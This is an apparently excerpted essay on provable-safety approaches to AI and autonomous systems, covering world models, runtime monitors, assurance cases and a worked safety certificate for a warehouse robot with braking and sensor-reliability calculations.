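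The usual remedy is to prove the claim for every starting condition that fits the measurements. If a robot's position is measured to within ten centimetres, the verifier can check all positions in that range. This works less well for a new drug, because the measurements fit so many different bodies that the drug would probably harm at least one of them, making a proof impossible.

Restricting the domain avoids some of this difficulty but narrows the claim. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the proof needs only the list and the machine's design. They also propose a system that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below some limit. That would require a model of how molecular structure causes disease, including diseases nobody has seen.

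### People, and harms without a definition

Some harms are hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and how, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer can specify a measurable substitute, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that tracks harm in ordinary use may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. Specifying the behaviour of the whole system is sometimes easier. For example, a developer can require that a car not touch anyone without formally defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which nobody can do.

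The world model must also allow for what people may do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterministic models, which give a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then show that every behaviour in the set meets the specification. Aineto and Scala's complete model similarly keeps every outcome that the record has not ruled out.

The set of possible outcomes must be large enough to include what actually happens and small enough to be useful. If a pedestrian could be anywhere a second from now, no moving car is provably safe. A limit on walking speed solves that problem, but it is not clear what comparable limit would apply to how a person's beliefs change. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, includes AI systems that might model and exploit human psychology among the systems it could be used on. A commenter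 asks how anyone would build a model certain to include all the ways a mind can respond, or specify that an AI system does not exploit them. The proposals contain no convincing answer. For now, the approach seems better suited to systems that control machines than to systems that converse with people.

Agustin Martinez Suñe disputes another criticism, that the approach promises a zero failure rate. The specification can instead limit the probability of harm. This aim is more realistic, but someone then has to justify the probabilities in the model, usually by estimating them from finite data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) favours using formal verification alongside other methods but thinks that many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

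### Checking the assumptions during use

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is wrong. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but these guarantees depend on assumptions. For example, a monitor can detect that a bridge has closed, which checking the proof would not reveal.

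Switching off a moving car's controller after an alarm is dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. For cars, they suggest giving the backup a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. For example, it might only have to stop at the roadside, without predicting what other drivers intend. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. This matters because even a reliable backup can't help if the alarm comes too late for the car to stop.

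Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier certifies it again. A shorter period gives the verifier fewer steps to check.

### Assurance cases

Safety engineers can also combine evidence before deployment in an assurance case, or safety case, which divides a broad claim such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city" into smaller claims and supports each with tests, analysis or operating experience. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires such a case for driverless cars. It also requires measurements during use to check whether the claims still hold, but it sets no pass mark for road tests.

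The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to recognise a person carrying a large box. Developers look for conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations. They can't list the unknown ones, but they can put an upper bound on how often new ones appear. If 3,000 independent hours of driving reveal no new kind of hazard, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that new kinds appear less than about once in 1,000 hours.

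The two approaches are compatible because an assurance case can include a proof as one piece of evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a safety case with quantified guarantees, based on theory, tests or both. The arithmetic behind such guarantees needs checking. For example, they write that after a million safe miles, a car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that record supports the claim with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million miles.

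The weakness of an assurance case is that people must judge whether the smaller claims together establish the main one. Unlike the steps of a proof, the completeness of a list of hazards cannot be checked mechanically. A formal proof still requires the same judgement, because someone must decide what to include in the world model.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes making artificial general intelligence (AGI) illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports testing more than proof, because the bounds for drugs come from trials on patients.

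### Certificates for models that keep learning

Both approaches are harder to apply when the model changes after approval. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents verify their models while they learn. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and presents a research agenda without experiments. Its example is a robot that must deliver packages in a warehouse without colliding with workers or other robots.

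The robot turns this specification into a reward to learn from. As it learns, it also estimates how far its simplified model can differ from the warehouse in each area. Suppose it has trained mostly in the main corridor, and its model predicts that a shortcut it has rarely used is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the robot has never encountered one there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the robot has too little data about it, whatever the model predicts.

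If a corridor is blocked, a language model revises the specification and writes a new world model as a program. A verifier checks the program and returns any counterexamples. The robot tries the result and collects more data. Delgrange also suggests keeping every world model that plausibly fits the data, and accepting a new policy only if it is better in all of them.

The check on the written program only compares it with the specification, so if the language model leaves out the forklifts, the program can pass even though the robot may meet one. An agent that keeps recomputing its certificate needs confidence sequences instead of ordinary confidence intervals. A regulator can't approve the future model in advance, so it would have to approve the procedure for revising the model.

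Some developers may want to test a new controller by running it in a learned world model before deployment. Wang and colleagues, whose survey of safe world models covers 163 works, point out that this evidence depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the controller and covers the conditions of use. A controller and a simulator that learned from the same recordings may both have failed to learn about the forklifts. The survey also distinguishes the information needed for a task from the information needed for safety; for example, two situations can have the same expected reward even if someone is standing behind a shelf in only one of them.

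### A certificate for a warehouse robot

A useful certificate for Delgrange's robot could combine a learned action model, a worst-case calculation and a test of the sensors. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1.3 seconds and 0.8 metres to stop. Nobody has to predict where the forklifts are going if mechanical limiters hold them to 3 metres per second. In 1.3 seconds a forklift covers at most 3.9 metres. With 0.1 metres for measurement error, the robot must start braking when anything comes within

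0.8 + 3.9 + 0.1 = 4.8 metres.

The robot will then be at rest before a forklift can reach it. A forklift could still hit the stationary robot, so the certificate can't claim that there will be no collisions. At half the speed, the distance the robot needs to stop in time falls to about 2.8 metres. Even at a crawl, it needs 1 metre, because the forklift keeps moving while the robot reacts. If shelves hide traffic on the shortcut until it is half a metre away, the robot can't drive slowly enough to stop in time, and the certificate has to exclude the shortcut. A conformal margin around predicted forklift positions might be smaller, but it would hold only for traffic like that in the data.

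The calculation also assumes that the robot detects the forklift. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor misses at most one encounter in 1,000, testers need 2,995 encounters without a miss. At 200 encounters a day, a sensor at that limit would still miss one every five days on average. If a second sensor meets the same limit and the two fail independently, both will miss the same encounter at most once in a million encounters, or about once in almost 14 years. To show with 95% confidence that both sensors meet the limit, testers need 3,688 encounters in which neither sensor misses.

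Those tests don't establish that the sensors fail independently, since dust could blind both at once. Without assuming independence, the engineers can conclude only that the rate of joint misses is at most about one in 1,200. To justify the assumption, they would need a physical argument, for example that one sensor uses light and the other radar, and tests in dust and darkness.

| Part | What the certificate contains |
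|---|---|
| Claim | In the listed aisles, every planned action works. The robot is at rest before anyone or anything touches it, except in at most one encounter in a million, with 95% confidence. |
| Data | 412 recorded deliveries for the action model; 3,688 staged encounters for the sensors |
| Assumptions | Actions have fixed effects and plain lists of preconditions. The record is correct, and only the robot moves its packages. Nothing exceeds 3 metres per second. The brakes perform as stated. The sensors fail independently, and the staged encounters resemble real ones. |
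| Monitor | Compares each predicted state with the observed one; measures forklift speeds and every braking distance; records each object that only one sensor detects |
| Withdrawal | One failed action, one speeding forklift or one long stop; too many misses by either sensor; any change to the layout, sensors or software |

The 412 deliveries are the earlier bound for lifted actions, which applies if the robot's actions have the same form as the truck's. This bound concerns only how often the planner finds a plan. The claim that planned actions work allows no failures, so one failed action is enough to withdraw it.

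A single miss by a sensor does not show that its miss rate exceeds a limit of one in 1,000. In a month with 6,000 encounters, a sensor exactly at the limit would miss six on average, and it would miss 11 or more only about 4% of the time. Eleven misses would therefore be a reasonable threshold for withdrawing the certificate. The monitor can count a miss only when the other sensor detects the object, so it can't count the dangerous cases, in which both sensors miss.

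The monitor also has to measure a forklift's speed from more than 4.8 metres away. If a limiter fails and a forklift travels at 4 metres per second, the robot needs 6.1 metres to stop in time. A monitor that first measures the forklift's speed at 4.8 metres would report the violation correctly, but too late for the robot to stop in that encounter.

After a withdrawal, the engineers don't always have to start again. If the site permanently allows 4 metres per second, they can recalculate the braking distance and keep the delivery records, though they must test the sensors at the longer range. If an aisle closes, they can remove it from the list, much as Waymo stopped using freeways. New detection software requires another 3,688 encounters, because the old ones tested a different detector.
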